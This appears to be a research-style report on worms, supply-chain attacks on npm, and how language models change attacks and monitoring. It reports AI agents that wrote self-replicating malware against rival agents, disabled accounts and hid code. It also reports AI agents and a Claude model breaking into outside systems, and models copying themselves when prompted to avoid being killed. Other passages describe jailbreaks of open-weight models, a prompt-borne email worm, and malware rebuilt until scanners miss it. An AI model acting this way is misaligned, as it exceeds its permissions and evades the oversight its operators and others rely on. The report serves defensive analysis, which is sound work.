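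The attackers abused the permissions of TanStack's own automatic build system rather than stealing an npm token (InfoQ, 2026). The malicious packages therefore carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. A monitor that accepted this record as proof of safety would have let them through. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the same worm reached roughly 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the main Python registry.

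Later that month, attackers used one compromised account to publish 639 malicious versions of the @antv packages in an hour. Woollacott (2026) says in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that defenders quickly halted the attack. But the worm's code was public by then, and Unit 42, a security research group, warned that any competent attacker could repeat the attack.

Even 20 minutes is a long time for a popular package. The storage library keyv normally has about 127 million downloads a week, or roughly 250,000 every 20 minutes. Many of those are of older versions, so a new malicious version would reach far fewer machines. But the worm needs only a few machines that hold publishing tokens to keep spreading.

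### Checking packages before release

npm can stop this clock by holding a new version until it has been checked. On 28 July 2026, it started scanning every version before anyone could install it. The delay is usually about five minutes and can reach 15 or more, as GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains. A worm cannot spread through a package during that delay, but the scan still has to recognise it.

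A week later, on 4 August, the scan failed to stop the ChainDrop worm, which attackers released after taking over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the worm infected more than 430 packages, again with valid provenance. The "two billion" refers to the packages' normal monthly installs, not the number of machines that installed the worm. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions, while Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* counts 2,225 versions.

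In September, the scan missed four packages that were much easier to detect, and Aikido found them instead. They carried exactly the same worm as the @antv attack, 111 days after that worm had last appeared. Its fingerprint had been public for months, so a simple comparison with a list of known worms should have caught it.

Unfamiliar worms are harder to block because npm has to avoid holding up harmless software. GitHub says developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. GitHub therefore had people confirm a detection before acting on it, which gives a worm more time to spread if the package is already available.

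Another approach is to require a person to approve each release. Nicholas Weaver, who helped design the scan detector described earlier, called for this in September 2025 and expected it to slow such worms before they could spread. According to GitHub, npm introduced an optional version in May 2026, in which a person has to approve a package after the automatic build submits it. When this is turned on, a stolen token alone cannot publish the worm, even if no monitor recognises the worm.

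GitHub also planned to restrict the scripts that run during installation, which most of these worms had used to start quickly. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm that appeared on npm and PyPI at the end of September and waited until somebody ran the infected code. Waiting slows a worm but lets it avoid checks that cover only installation. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) lists several separate campaigns that, by October, had used the same cycle of stealing credentials and publishing more infected packages.

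### Outbreaks that never became famous

These cases probably make monitors look worse than they are. GitHub finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages every day. Some of that code might have spread if npm had not removed it, but a worm stopped at its first copy rarely gets a name or a detailed investigation. Nobody knows how many outbreaks have been prevented this way. The histories would also omit any slow worm that no one has noticed, which would make monitors look better than they are.

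Nobody can also rerun an outbreak without the monitor, or with half as many patched machines. Riden's three worms differed from one another and faced different defences. When Code Red returned in August, patching was better and defenders knew it was coming.

Counting addresses over two weeks greatly exaggerated the Code Red outbreak, because many Internet providers gave the same machine a new address each time it connected. Researchers saw the worm coming from about two million addresses in the first half of August 2001, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Most of the detection times for the package worms come from companies that sell monitoring and have a reason to publicise their successes. Their public reports are still useful evidence, because other companies can check when a package appeared and when npm removed it.

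The table compares the outbreaks for which there is enough information about the response:

| Outbreak | Growth | Who noticed | Response | What ended or slowed the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | Doubled every 37 minutes or less | Researchers monitoring unused addresses | Scattered filters and patches, too late for most victims | Few machines left, then a built-in timer |
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Operators of overloaded networks | Filters within an hour, too late | Full network links, then few machines left |
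| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of machines in about two months | Security researchers | Blocked the authors' commands after about three months | Patching and gradual clean-up |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Doubled every 1.2 hours (estimate) | Victims and researchers | Kill switch after seven hours | The kill switch, found by luck |
| NotPetya, 2017 | One bank's network in 45 seconds | Victims | Too late inside affected networks | Few machines left within reach |
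| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | At least 187 packages in two days | Security researchers | Package removal and an upload filter within days | Probably both, with cancelled tokens |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | 796 packages | Aikido's monitor, after about three hours | Postman cancelled its token three and a half hours after infection | Package removal and cancelled tokens |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 42 packages in six minutes | An outside researcher, within 20 minutes | Warnings and removal soon after discovery | Package removal |

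## What changes when a worm can reason about its targets?

Each worm described so far carried a fixed set of attacks chosen by its author, so a machine was safe if it lacked the weaknesses they exploited. An adaptive worm uses a language model to examine each machine and write an attack for whatever weakness it finds. In June 2026, researchers in Canada and Britain showed that such a worm could spread through a test network. It spread slowly enough for people to respond, but no single patch or filter would have stopped all its attacks.

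### Seven days on a test network

Guan and colleagues wanted to know whether a worm could run entirely on computers it had captured, without using an AI company's service. They chose an open-weight model from 2025, which anybody can download and run. It fitted on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. They did not retrain the model, but added software that kept notes, operated tools and looked up information about known flaws. They have withheld the details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

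The test network imitated a company's, with 33 simulated machines running various versions of Linux and Windows. Five of them counted as having GPUs. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness. Some had published flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others had common mistakes such as a default password. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days.

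On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 per cent) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62 per cent). Guan and colleagues report that it took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but they divide the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses instead of by all 33 machines. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run was seven.

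The worm identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of attempts, but only 44 per cent of attempts to take control succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code. Other copies then tried the same machine, and one of them usually got in eventually.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the training data for the worm's model ended. The worm looked up the published descriptions and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders therefore can't assume that a worm running on an old model can exploit only old flaws.

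In the main runs, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the worm did not have to install its model on captured machines. In a separate test with real GPUs, it installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm starting with a single GPU might have spread more slowly than theirs did.

### An unusually easy target

Every machine on the network was vulnerable and could reach every other. None ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any other program that might have detected the worm. The experiment therefore shows what the worm could do unopposed, but not whether it could find a few weak machines among many well-maintained ones or survive on a monitored network.

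Well-maintained machines would probably slow this worm considerably, because it made hundreds of queries to the model for each target. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine before giving up, it would spread at about a tenth of the speed.

Outside experts disagree about how worrying the result is. One called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, while others see no reason to panic, according to Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, because the researchers deliberately left out anything that would conceal the worm.

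Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of experts. The experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to suppose that AI capable of building worms was widely available. They took the general danger seriously but disagreed about what AI companies should do.

### Hours instead of seconds

The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. In the susceptible-infected model, an outbreak starting from one machine reaches half of N machines after ln(N − 1)/β. With N = 33, this gives

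β = ln(32)/5 = 0.69 per day

The number of infected machines would then double once a day, and the blacklisting budget, 1/β, would be about 35 hours, compared with 12 seconds for Slammer.

However, the measured growth did not follow this model. The number of infected machines rose in a nearly straight line at first, by about 3.3 a day, and then levelled off. If the first machine alone was infecting others at that rate, β was 3.3 per day at the start, and a monitor would have had only about seven hours to block it.

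With 35 hours, a company could leave an alarm until the next morning, though not over a weekend, but with seven it would need somebody on duty at night.

A network of 33 machines is too small to show which estimate is better. Going from one infected machine to half the network takes only about four doublings, and the worm starts to run out of easy targets almost immediately. Copies of the worm also divided the targets among themselves to avoid duplicating work. All fifteen runs used this same network, so they show how much the outcome varies on it but not how the worm would grow on a larger one.

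The two ways of reading the data give very different predictions for a company with 10,000 equally vulnerable machines:

| Assumed growth | Blacklisting budget at the start | Time to reach 5,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling daily | 35 hours | 13 days |
| Linear, 3.3 machines a day | 7 hours | More than 4 years |

The second prediction is hard to believe, because thousands of infected machines could attack many targets at once. It might still hold for a while if the worm had so few GPUs that its copies had to wait for answers from the model. In that case, blocking an infected machine without a GPU would do little good, since other copies could use the computing time this freed. The monitor would do better to isolate the GPU machines first.

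Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of queries per target, and expect the worm to get faster as models and chips improve. If queries take most of the time and the model answers ten times as fast, the budgets fall to between 44 minutes and three and a half hours.

### No single flaw to patch

One patch would have protected a web server from Code Red. Against the Toronto worm, each machine needed its own weakness repaired, and some of those weaknesses were passwords or settings that no software company could patch. Repairing a machine still protects it if the repair covers everything the worm can find. But AI systems that write patches quickly would help less against this kind of worm than against one that uses a single flaw.

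Even a filter like Vigilante's, which can stop scrambled copies of an attack, covers only one flaw. Defenders would need up to 30 filters against a worm that exploits 30 flaws, and none of those filters would stop it from logging in with a stolen password.

The attacks varied much more than the worm itself. The prototype did not disguise its program or encrypt its communications, so a content signature might have matched the program as it moved to a new machine, even if it missed the attack that let the worm in. Several times, however, the worm changed its own code after an attack failed. If a worm did this often, a signature could have little left to match.

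Address blacklisting works equally well whichever weakness the worm used. It needs a new entry for every infected machine, but a worm that infects 20 machines in a week requires only about three entries a day, which one person could manage.

### What a monitor could look for

Guan and colleagues name three kinds of trace that their worm left consistently:

- Infected machines regularly connected to other machines through unusual ports.
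- The worm added new login keys to machines it had captured.
- It tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another.

They warn that these traces come from a prototype they made no effort to hide. A later worm could delete records on a machine it controls, or make its traffic resemble the network's normal traffic. A monitor that checks only for these three signs might therefore miss it.

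The model itself could be harder to hide. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The Toronto worm's model was smaller, since it fitted in a GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. But 80 gigabytes is about 200 million times the size of a Slammer packet, and would take almost 11 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

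Transfer of the model is a limited clue to infection, because only machines with GPUs need the model and a copy of the worm could download it from a public collection, as many legitimate users do. Infected machines without a GPU send their questions to an infected machine that has one. A security camera that starts exchanging long messages with a research server would be conspicuous, but the same traffic from an office computer might come from an employee who uses AI for work.

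Decoys may work better against an adaptive worm than against an ordinary one, because a worm that tries many kinds of attack should target a decoy that has almost any common weakness. Even a failed attack on a decoy is a useful warning. Guan and colleagues did not test decoys, and a language model might learn to recognise them.

A monitor's evidence should not come entirely from software running on the infected machine. Guan and colleagues' worm could rewrite its own program, so they did not trust its records and checked each machine independently. They also put the controls that confined the worm to the laboratory in a layer of software that the simulated machines could not reach. A company could similarly enforce blocks on its network equipment, as it would against a worm like Witty.

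### Why an AI company cannot switch it off

When a program uses a language model through a company's online service, the company can refuse dangerous requests, limit the number of requests or close the account. It can do none of this when the model runs on a captured machine, because the requests never reach the company. The model's developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but Guan and colleagues point out that somebody who controls the machine can get around this training.

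Some open-weight models are released with little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities, in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models, though the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer.

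Guan and colleagues say that disabling any group of infected machines would not stop their worm, because the remaining copies could continue and reinfect repaired machines. That claim is too strong if the group includes every machine running the model. The remaining copies would then have no model to use unless they could find another GPU or an online service. If they used stolen accounts with an AI company, that company could again help contain the worm, because it could see their requests and cut them off.

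### Dividing the network

Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and restricting the traffic between them. Guan and colleagues call their undivided network a worst case and recommend segmentation, but they did not measure how much it would have helped.

Splitting the 33 machines into three sealed groups of 11 would have limited the worm to at most 11 machines, instead of the average of 20 it infected. At the observed rate of 62 per cent, it would have infected about seven. Segmentation would also have kept some passwords out of its reach, because the password it needed for one machine was often stored on another. But real companies need some traffic between groups, and every permitted connection is a possible route for the worm.

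Segmenting the network probably does more to limit the damage from an adaptive worm than to slow it. The worm spends most of its time studying machines it can reach, so it may spread just as fast inside its own segment until it runs out of targets there. The monitor would still have roughly the same number of hours to block each machine, but fewer machines would be infected if it blocked them too late.

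*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching still work against an adaptive worm. Like every earlier worm, it needs a route to its next victim and a weakness to exploit there.

### Language models that copy themselves

Other researchers have tested whether a model can copy itself at all, usually in simpler settings. Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University reported an early success in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). The task was fairly easy because the model only had to copy files and start a second instance of itself, without breaking into another computer.

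WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that in a later study by Pan's group, 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". More recently, the group found that models given a little prompting would break into remote computers and copy themselves there to obtain more resources. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could do this, although the largest models are many times that size. These tests show that models can copy themselves, but they provide less evidence about how often a model would try without such a prompt.

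AI models have quickly become better at replicating themselves in tests. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate steps of replication, and none could do them all. The models were good at obtaining computing power but had trouble installing themselves on it and keeping their access. A year later, the research group Palisade had models break into test machines and copy themselves there. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks* (Basckeira, 2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in one year, and that a smaller open-weight model on a single GPU succeeded 33 per cent of the time.

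Tests on prepared targets can show a monitor's designers that copying is possible, but not how much time they would have to respond. The success rate leaves out how long the model takes to find each victim, so it does not give a contact rate. The tests also usually include no one trying to stop the model.

Another kind of AI worm consists only of text. Guan and colleagues cite RAGworm, a prompt that tells an AI email assistant to pass it on, so that it reaches other people's assistants. RAGworm spreads through language models, whereas the Toronto worm uses one to plan its attacks. If the prompt stays the same, a mail server could filter it much as mail servers filtered "ILOVEYOU".

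### Worms on television boxes

In October 2026, newspapers and broadcasters reported that "AI worms" might soon infect household devices. The reports came from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, think small models may be able to copy themselves among cheap connected devices within months, and that such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. They expect it to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

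The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises three tests behind the warning. In the first, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In the second, the researchers spread a larger model over 15 Android television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. In the third, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to copy a model across eight simulated Android devices and reached all eight in four of five trials.

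At 0.39 tokens per second, a 200-word answer takes about 11 minutes. If the worm needed 300 such answers to attack one target, as the Toronto worm's "hundreds" of queries suggest, it would spend more than two days on each target. This fits the estimate that the number of infections would take days to double.

The devices in the third test had an open port that required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in. It also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux project, objected that the tests showed no hacking and no self-replication, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter for *The Register* had similar doubts.

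Kurtzer is right that no model in these tests broke into a device and then continued the attack from there. Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged both shortcuts and called their results an upper bound for real devices. Their forecast depends on small models catching up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which they describe as a rough estimate. Even if they do catch up, somebody would have to show that one system could do all the steps on real hardware.

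If such a worm doubled every three days, the blacklisting budget would be a little over four days. That would be ample for a company with a monitor, but few people monitor their television boxes, and the makers may no longer supply patches. An Internet provider might be the only organisation able to see and block the traffic.

### A worm that nobody asked for

People usually have to write a worm or tell a model to spread. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, however, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) produced a worm while trying to finish an ordinary programming job. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model a shared Python program. Each copy had to convert the program to a different programming language, so none could succeed without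 undoing the others' work.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that AI agents that did not know about each other noticed conflicting changes and wrote self-replicating code to attack their rivals within four hours. They also disabled user accounts, stopped the other agents' programs and tried to hide the code.

The researchers designed the task to create a conflict, so it can't show how often this would happen at a company. But SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic meant the task to reflect behaviour it had already seen in real use. Such agents are hard to monitor because they start inside the network with permission to change files and run programs. A rule against outsiders would not stop them, so the monitor would have to detect an approved agent copying code to places where its task did not require it.

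### Break-ins that people noticed late

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had started all the agents itself, and they worked together rather than copying themselves from machine to machine, so they were not a worm. According to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of them had joined the attack by the end, so either monitoring had failed to detect it early or nobody had acted on it in time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the public learned of the agents' secret coordination on 5 August, when OpenAI researchers described it in a conference talk.

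In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Anthropic did not discover this until August, about seven months later. It had already searched roughly 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the Internet and found three other break-ins, but the AI agents it used for the search overlooked a set of records that included the January case. Staff came across those records only while gathering material to share with METR.

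That model was not spreading either, so the delay did not let an outbreak grow. A worm that doubled once a day would have infected over a million machines in 20 days, if it could find that many. Anthropic had a full record of what its model did, which few companies would have for a worm, but the record did not help until somebody looked at the right part of it.

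## Who gains as attackers and monitors adapt to each other?

Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades, and most of these changes have made the work harder for both. From about 2005, better-protected software made large worms too difficult for most lone hackers to create. Language models are now making attacks easier again. They also help defenders find flaws, but defenders benefit only when patches are installed on the machines that need them.

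### How each move shifted the costs

Signatures required little work from defenders. An analyst had to study a worm only once, and any number of machines could then use the resulting signature, while the attacker had to alter the worm or write a new one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same cycle in espionage, where groups built custom tools, used them until defenders had signatures for them, and then had to start again.

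Code that changes form shifted the burden back to defenders. A tool to scramble the code had to be written only once, and by 2005 attackers could download one for free. Defenders now needed several samples of each worm, more computing time and a stock of harmless traffic to test their signatures against.

Defenders then began to monitor behaviour, such as how many new machines a program contacts. A worm can avoid detection by spreading slowly or by getting a list of targets in advance, but both take the attacker time. Monitoring behaviour also makes work for defenders, because harmless programs sometimes behave like worms and somebody has to investigate the alarms.

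Recent worms have spread in ways that resemble normal use, through package updates and stolen passwords. This burdens defenders the most, because any rule strict enough to stop such a worm also disrupts ordinary work. The npm registry now delays every new version by about five minutes, and human approval takes up developers' time. The attacker loses some speed, since the worm has to wait for somebody to install an infected package.

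Attackers did not adopt these methods in order. The 1988 worm already guessed passwords, and fifteen years later Slammer used no disguise. Attackers adapt only when their old methods stop working, so defenders can't safely drop an old defence just because newer worms avoid it.

### Malware that an AI rebuilt whenever scanners caught it

One group of attackers has automated the way it adapts to monitors. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations for espionage, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic does not describe the group's malware as a worm.

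The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware, repeating this until no product detected it. The people involved mostly refined the agents' instructions.

The faster attackers rebuild blocked malware, the more of the time it goes undetected. Suppose defenders take a week to recognise and block each new version. If the attacker then needs three weeks to rebuild, the malware goes undetected for roughly one week in four. If rebuilding takes an hour, it goes undetected more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this cycle back onto defenders, although it says only that attackers can "in theory" rebuild faster than defenders respond.

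The security company ReversingLabs received five versions of one of the group's programs in 25 days. Rebuilding the program had given each version a different fingerprint, so a list of known fingerprints, the simplest kind of detection, would have missed every new one. But when the company compared the files by similarity, it found only two variants. ReversingLabs says it cannot tell from its data whether an AI made the changes.

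It is also unclear how common such automation is. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gives no overall figures for misuse. The Russia-linked group used Anthropic's models, so the company could see the activity and stop it. The group would have avoided that risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

Automated rebuilding would add little to a worm as fast as Slammer, because such a worm infects most of its victims before anyone has written the first signature, but it could help a worm that takes days to spread. If a new version appeared soon after each signature, content filtering would lose most of its advantage over blacklisting.

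Attackers also target the monitors. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had AI agents search for flaws around the clock. The group concentrated on a major intrusion detection product and found several previously unknown flaws in it. The Witty worm spread through a flaw in the same kind of product.

### When detectors improve too

Better attacks don't always give attackers the advantage. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled phishing, in which an attacker sends messages to trick people into giving access. They calculated the chance that at least one person falls for a message while no person or machine reports any of them.

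Sending more messages raises the chance that somebody clicks, but also the chance that somebody reports one. There is therefore a best number to send:

| Situation | Chance that a person clicks | Chance that a machine reports a message | Best number of messages | Chance of undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3 per cent | 1 per cent | 26 | 28 per cent |
| AI writes as well as a skilled human attacker | 30 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 | 84 per cent |
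| The detector improves as well | 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 2 | 28 per cent |

The better detector brings the attacker's chance of success back to where it started. It also makes sending more than a couple of messages risky, which would hurt an email worm more than a spy, because a worm needs many victims. Lohn and Jackson warn that a 25 per cent detection rate may be optimistic. They assume that a single report lets defenders find all the other messages, which might not hold if an AI wrote each one differently.

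### A worm that knows how the defence works

*Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense* (2005), by Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari of SRI International, examines what a worm could achieve if it made the best possible move every time. The researchers used a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a simplified system. The checker either proves that a statement holds for that system or produces a counter-example, which in this case is a successful plan for the worm.

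The model contained up to nine networks, each behind its own router. When a network became infected, its router detected the infection and alerted a fixed group of other routers. A router's alert level rose by 3 with each alert it issued or received, and fell by 1 in each time step. If the defence required two alerts, a router started blocking the worm when its level reached 6 and stopped if the level fell back to 0. Because the level fell between time steps, two alerts in different steps were not enough on their own. A router also had to wait before repeating an alert, so one infected network could not make the whole group start blocking.

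In each time step, every network infected by the worm could attack any one other network or do nothing, so the number of infected networks could at most double in each step. An attack succeeded unless a router blocked it, blocking never failed, and infected networks never recovered.

The checker tested several definitions of success:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| An uninfected network that receives enough alerts at once stays uninfected | Proved in every run that finished |
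| Every infected network eventually blocks the worm | Not guaranteed |
| Every infected network eventually blocks the worm, and at least one network is still uninfected | Not guaranteed in almost any setting |
| Either every infected network eventually blocks the worm, or at least one network escapes for good | Proved in every run that finished |

Briesemeister and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the defence can help keep a worm from infecting everyone. But the result also holds if the worm infects all the networks and every router then starts blocking. In that case, the blocking would help nobody inside those networks.

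Whether the worm could infect every network depended mainly on how many alerts the routers required. It never could if one alert was enough and each router alerted at least one other, but it usually could if routers waited for two or more. In the exceptions the researchers found, routers required two alerts and there were six to nine networks, with all or nearly all of them in each group. The worms that infected every network timed their attacks and chose their targets so that no uninfected router received enough alerts at once.

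Acting on a single alert therefore gives the strongest guarantee but makes false alarms much more disruptive. With 70 false alarms a day, as in the earlier company example, routers that shared every alert would repeatedly block harmless traffic. The model leaves out this disruption because its routers never raise false alarms.

Briesemeister and colleagues suggest changing the groups at random from time to time and making the alert level fall less predictably, so that attackers can't design a worm around them. Random groups would require the routers to coordinate more. Randomness would also make the defence harder to check, because a counter-example might result from unlucky random choices in the defence rather than from a well-designed worm.

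The results cover only very small systems, and many runs with nine networks did not finish within twelve hours. The model also gives the worm an unrealistic advantage, because the checker can try every plan and keep one that works. A real worm would have to find out which networks share alerts, and one badly chosen attack could expose it.

### When more searching helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

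Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides may favour attackers at first and defenders later. This could happen with software flaws, for example.

Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find a fraction x of them, searching independently. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers are left with

100x(1 − x)

flaws they can use. While both sides search very little, attackers find few flaws. As both search more, attackers find many that defenders have missed. Eventually defenders find nearly everything, and little remains for attackers.

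Now suppose that defenders repair only a fraction p of the flaws they find. The number left to attackers becomes 100x(1 − px), and the outcome can be very different:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 38 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 50 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 50 |

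More searching starts to help defenders only when x exceeds 1/(2p), which never happens if they repair half or less of what they find.

By November 2026, maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws that Project Glasswing had reported to them, and owners still had to install those fixes. In this simple model, that share is far too small for more searching to help defenders. But it may rise as maintainers work through the backlog, and most attackers do not have an AI model as capable as the one Glasswing uses.

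The two sides' searches may not be independent either. If both use the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first.

### Do the flaws ever run out?

Defenders can find nearly everything only if there is an end to what anyone can find. Lohn and Jackson model the number of new flaws that searchers find per week as

R = Ct^(−α)

Here t is the number of weeks they have been searching, C is the initial rate and α sets how quickly new finds become rare. If α is greater than 1, the total approaches a limit. If α is less than 1, the total keeps growing as long as the search continues.

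Lohn and Jackson took their estimates from published data. A simple automated tool that feeds randomly altered inputs to a program had an α of between 2 and 4. People searching for flaws in return for rewards had an α of about 0.4. The formula starts after the first week. With an α of 3, which fits the paper's other figures, the tool would then find about 43 flaws no matter how long it ran. The people would find about 97 in a year and 416 in ten years.

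Lohn and Jackson also consider two possible AI searchers. One has the same α as people but works ten times as fast. If that means it does ten years of human searching in one year, it would find 416 flaws in the first year. The other starts at the human rate but has an α ten times smaller, because it is better at finding unusual flaws. It would find only about 270 flaws in the first year but about 2,500 in ten years, compared with 1,700 for the faster searcher.

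A developer who wants to leave few flaws for attackers to find after a program's release would benefit more from finding flaws faster. An AI that keeps finding new kinds of flaw for years also gives attackers a steady supply, so Lohn and Jackson think that advances in finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders. They acknowledge that no program has infinitely many flaws, but people who searched for flaws to earn rewards showed no sign of running out of them.

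### Writing patches or installing them

Lohn and Jackson also modelled the race between patching and exploitation that starts when a flaw becomes public. A patch already exists by then for 78 per cent of flaws, so the model covers only the rest. They estimate that half of the missing patches are ready after about ten days, and that it then takes 100 days for half of the affected systems to install a patch. They also estimate that attackers have a working exploit for half of the flaws after about seven weeks.

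The share of systems that attackers can break into is the share still without a patch multiplied by the share of flaws with a working exploit. In the model, it peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days and is still 8.5 per cent after a year. The other rows below come from putting faster patching into the same formulas:

| Change | Highest share exposed | Share exposed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 per cent | 8.5 per cent |
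| Developers write patches instantly | 36 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Owners install patches five times as fast | 28 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Writing exploits faster hurts defenders far more than writing patches faster helps them. If attackers could write every exploit instantly, every unpatched system would be exposed on the first day, and 78 per cent would still be exposed after 55 days. Installing patches five times as fast would reduce the share exposed after 55 days to 37 per cent.

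Attackers have since moved much closer to this case. In the 2026 figures given earlier, 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, while owners take a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are using. The figures cover different sets of flaws, so the comparison with the model is rough, but attackers seem to have sped up much more than owners have.

### Why there is no single balance

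Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that anyone can say whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. The balance could be measured by money, damage, the temptation to attack or the inconvenience of security. Even financial costs are hard to compare, because estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million.

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, along with 48 features of cyber conflict that other researchers had listed. Lohn then considered how AI might affect each of them and identified 44 expected changes, some of which help attackers and some defenders. Lohn describes the individual assessments as preliminary and uncertain.

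Two of the arguments seem to contradict each other. One is that attackers need to succeed only once, and the other is that they must get through every layer of defence. A single break-in may be enough for a spy, but a worm has to keep succeeding on one machine after another.

If each infected machine would otherwise infect three others on average, a monitor that prevents 70 per cent of those infections reduces the average to 0.9. Because that is below one, the outbreak dies out. The same monitor would be a poor defence against a spy, who could try again. A worm is one of the few attacks that an unreliable monitor can stop, provided the monitor covers enough machines and its mistakes do not all affect the same ones.

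Lohn also argues that attackers benefit from defenders' need for reliability. An attacker may not mind if a worm crashes one machine in ten, but a defender's mistake can cause widespread damage, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

### Why big worms became rare, and whether they will return

From 1998 to 2005, according to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and governments carried out the major attacks of recent years.

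Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle today is getting a suitable exploit. A worm like WannaCry needs one that works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with administrator privileges, and affects more than ten million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya had such exploits only because somebody leaked them from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, and both worms appeared within about two months.

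If this is right, defenders won the earlier round mainly by making machines harder to break into, and monitors played a smaller part. Other changes may also have contributed, such as criminals finding quieter kinds of theft more profitable. The estimate leaves out worms that rewrite their own code and those that mainly steal data, so it is of little use for judging the Toronto worm or the package worms, which did not need such a powerful exploit.

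To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, they multiply the probability that it could release a data-damaging worm within a year by the probability that it would want to. Calling the result p(i), the probability of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p(1))(1 − p(2)) … (1 − p(5))

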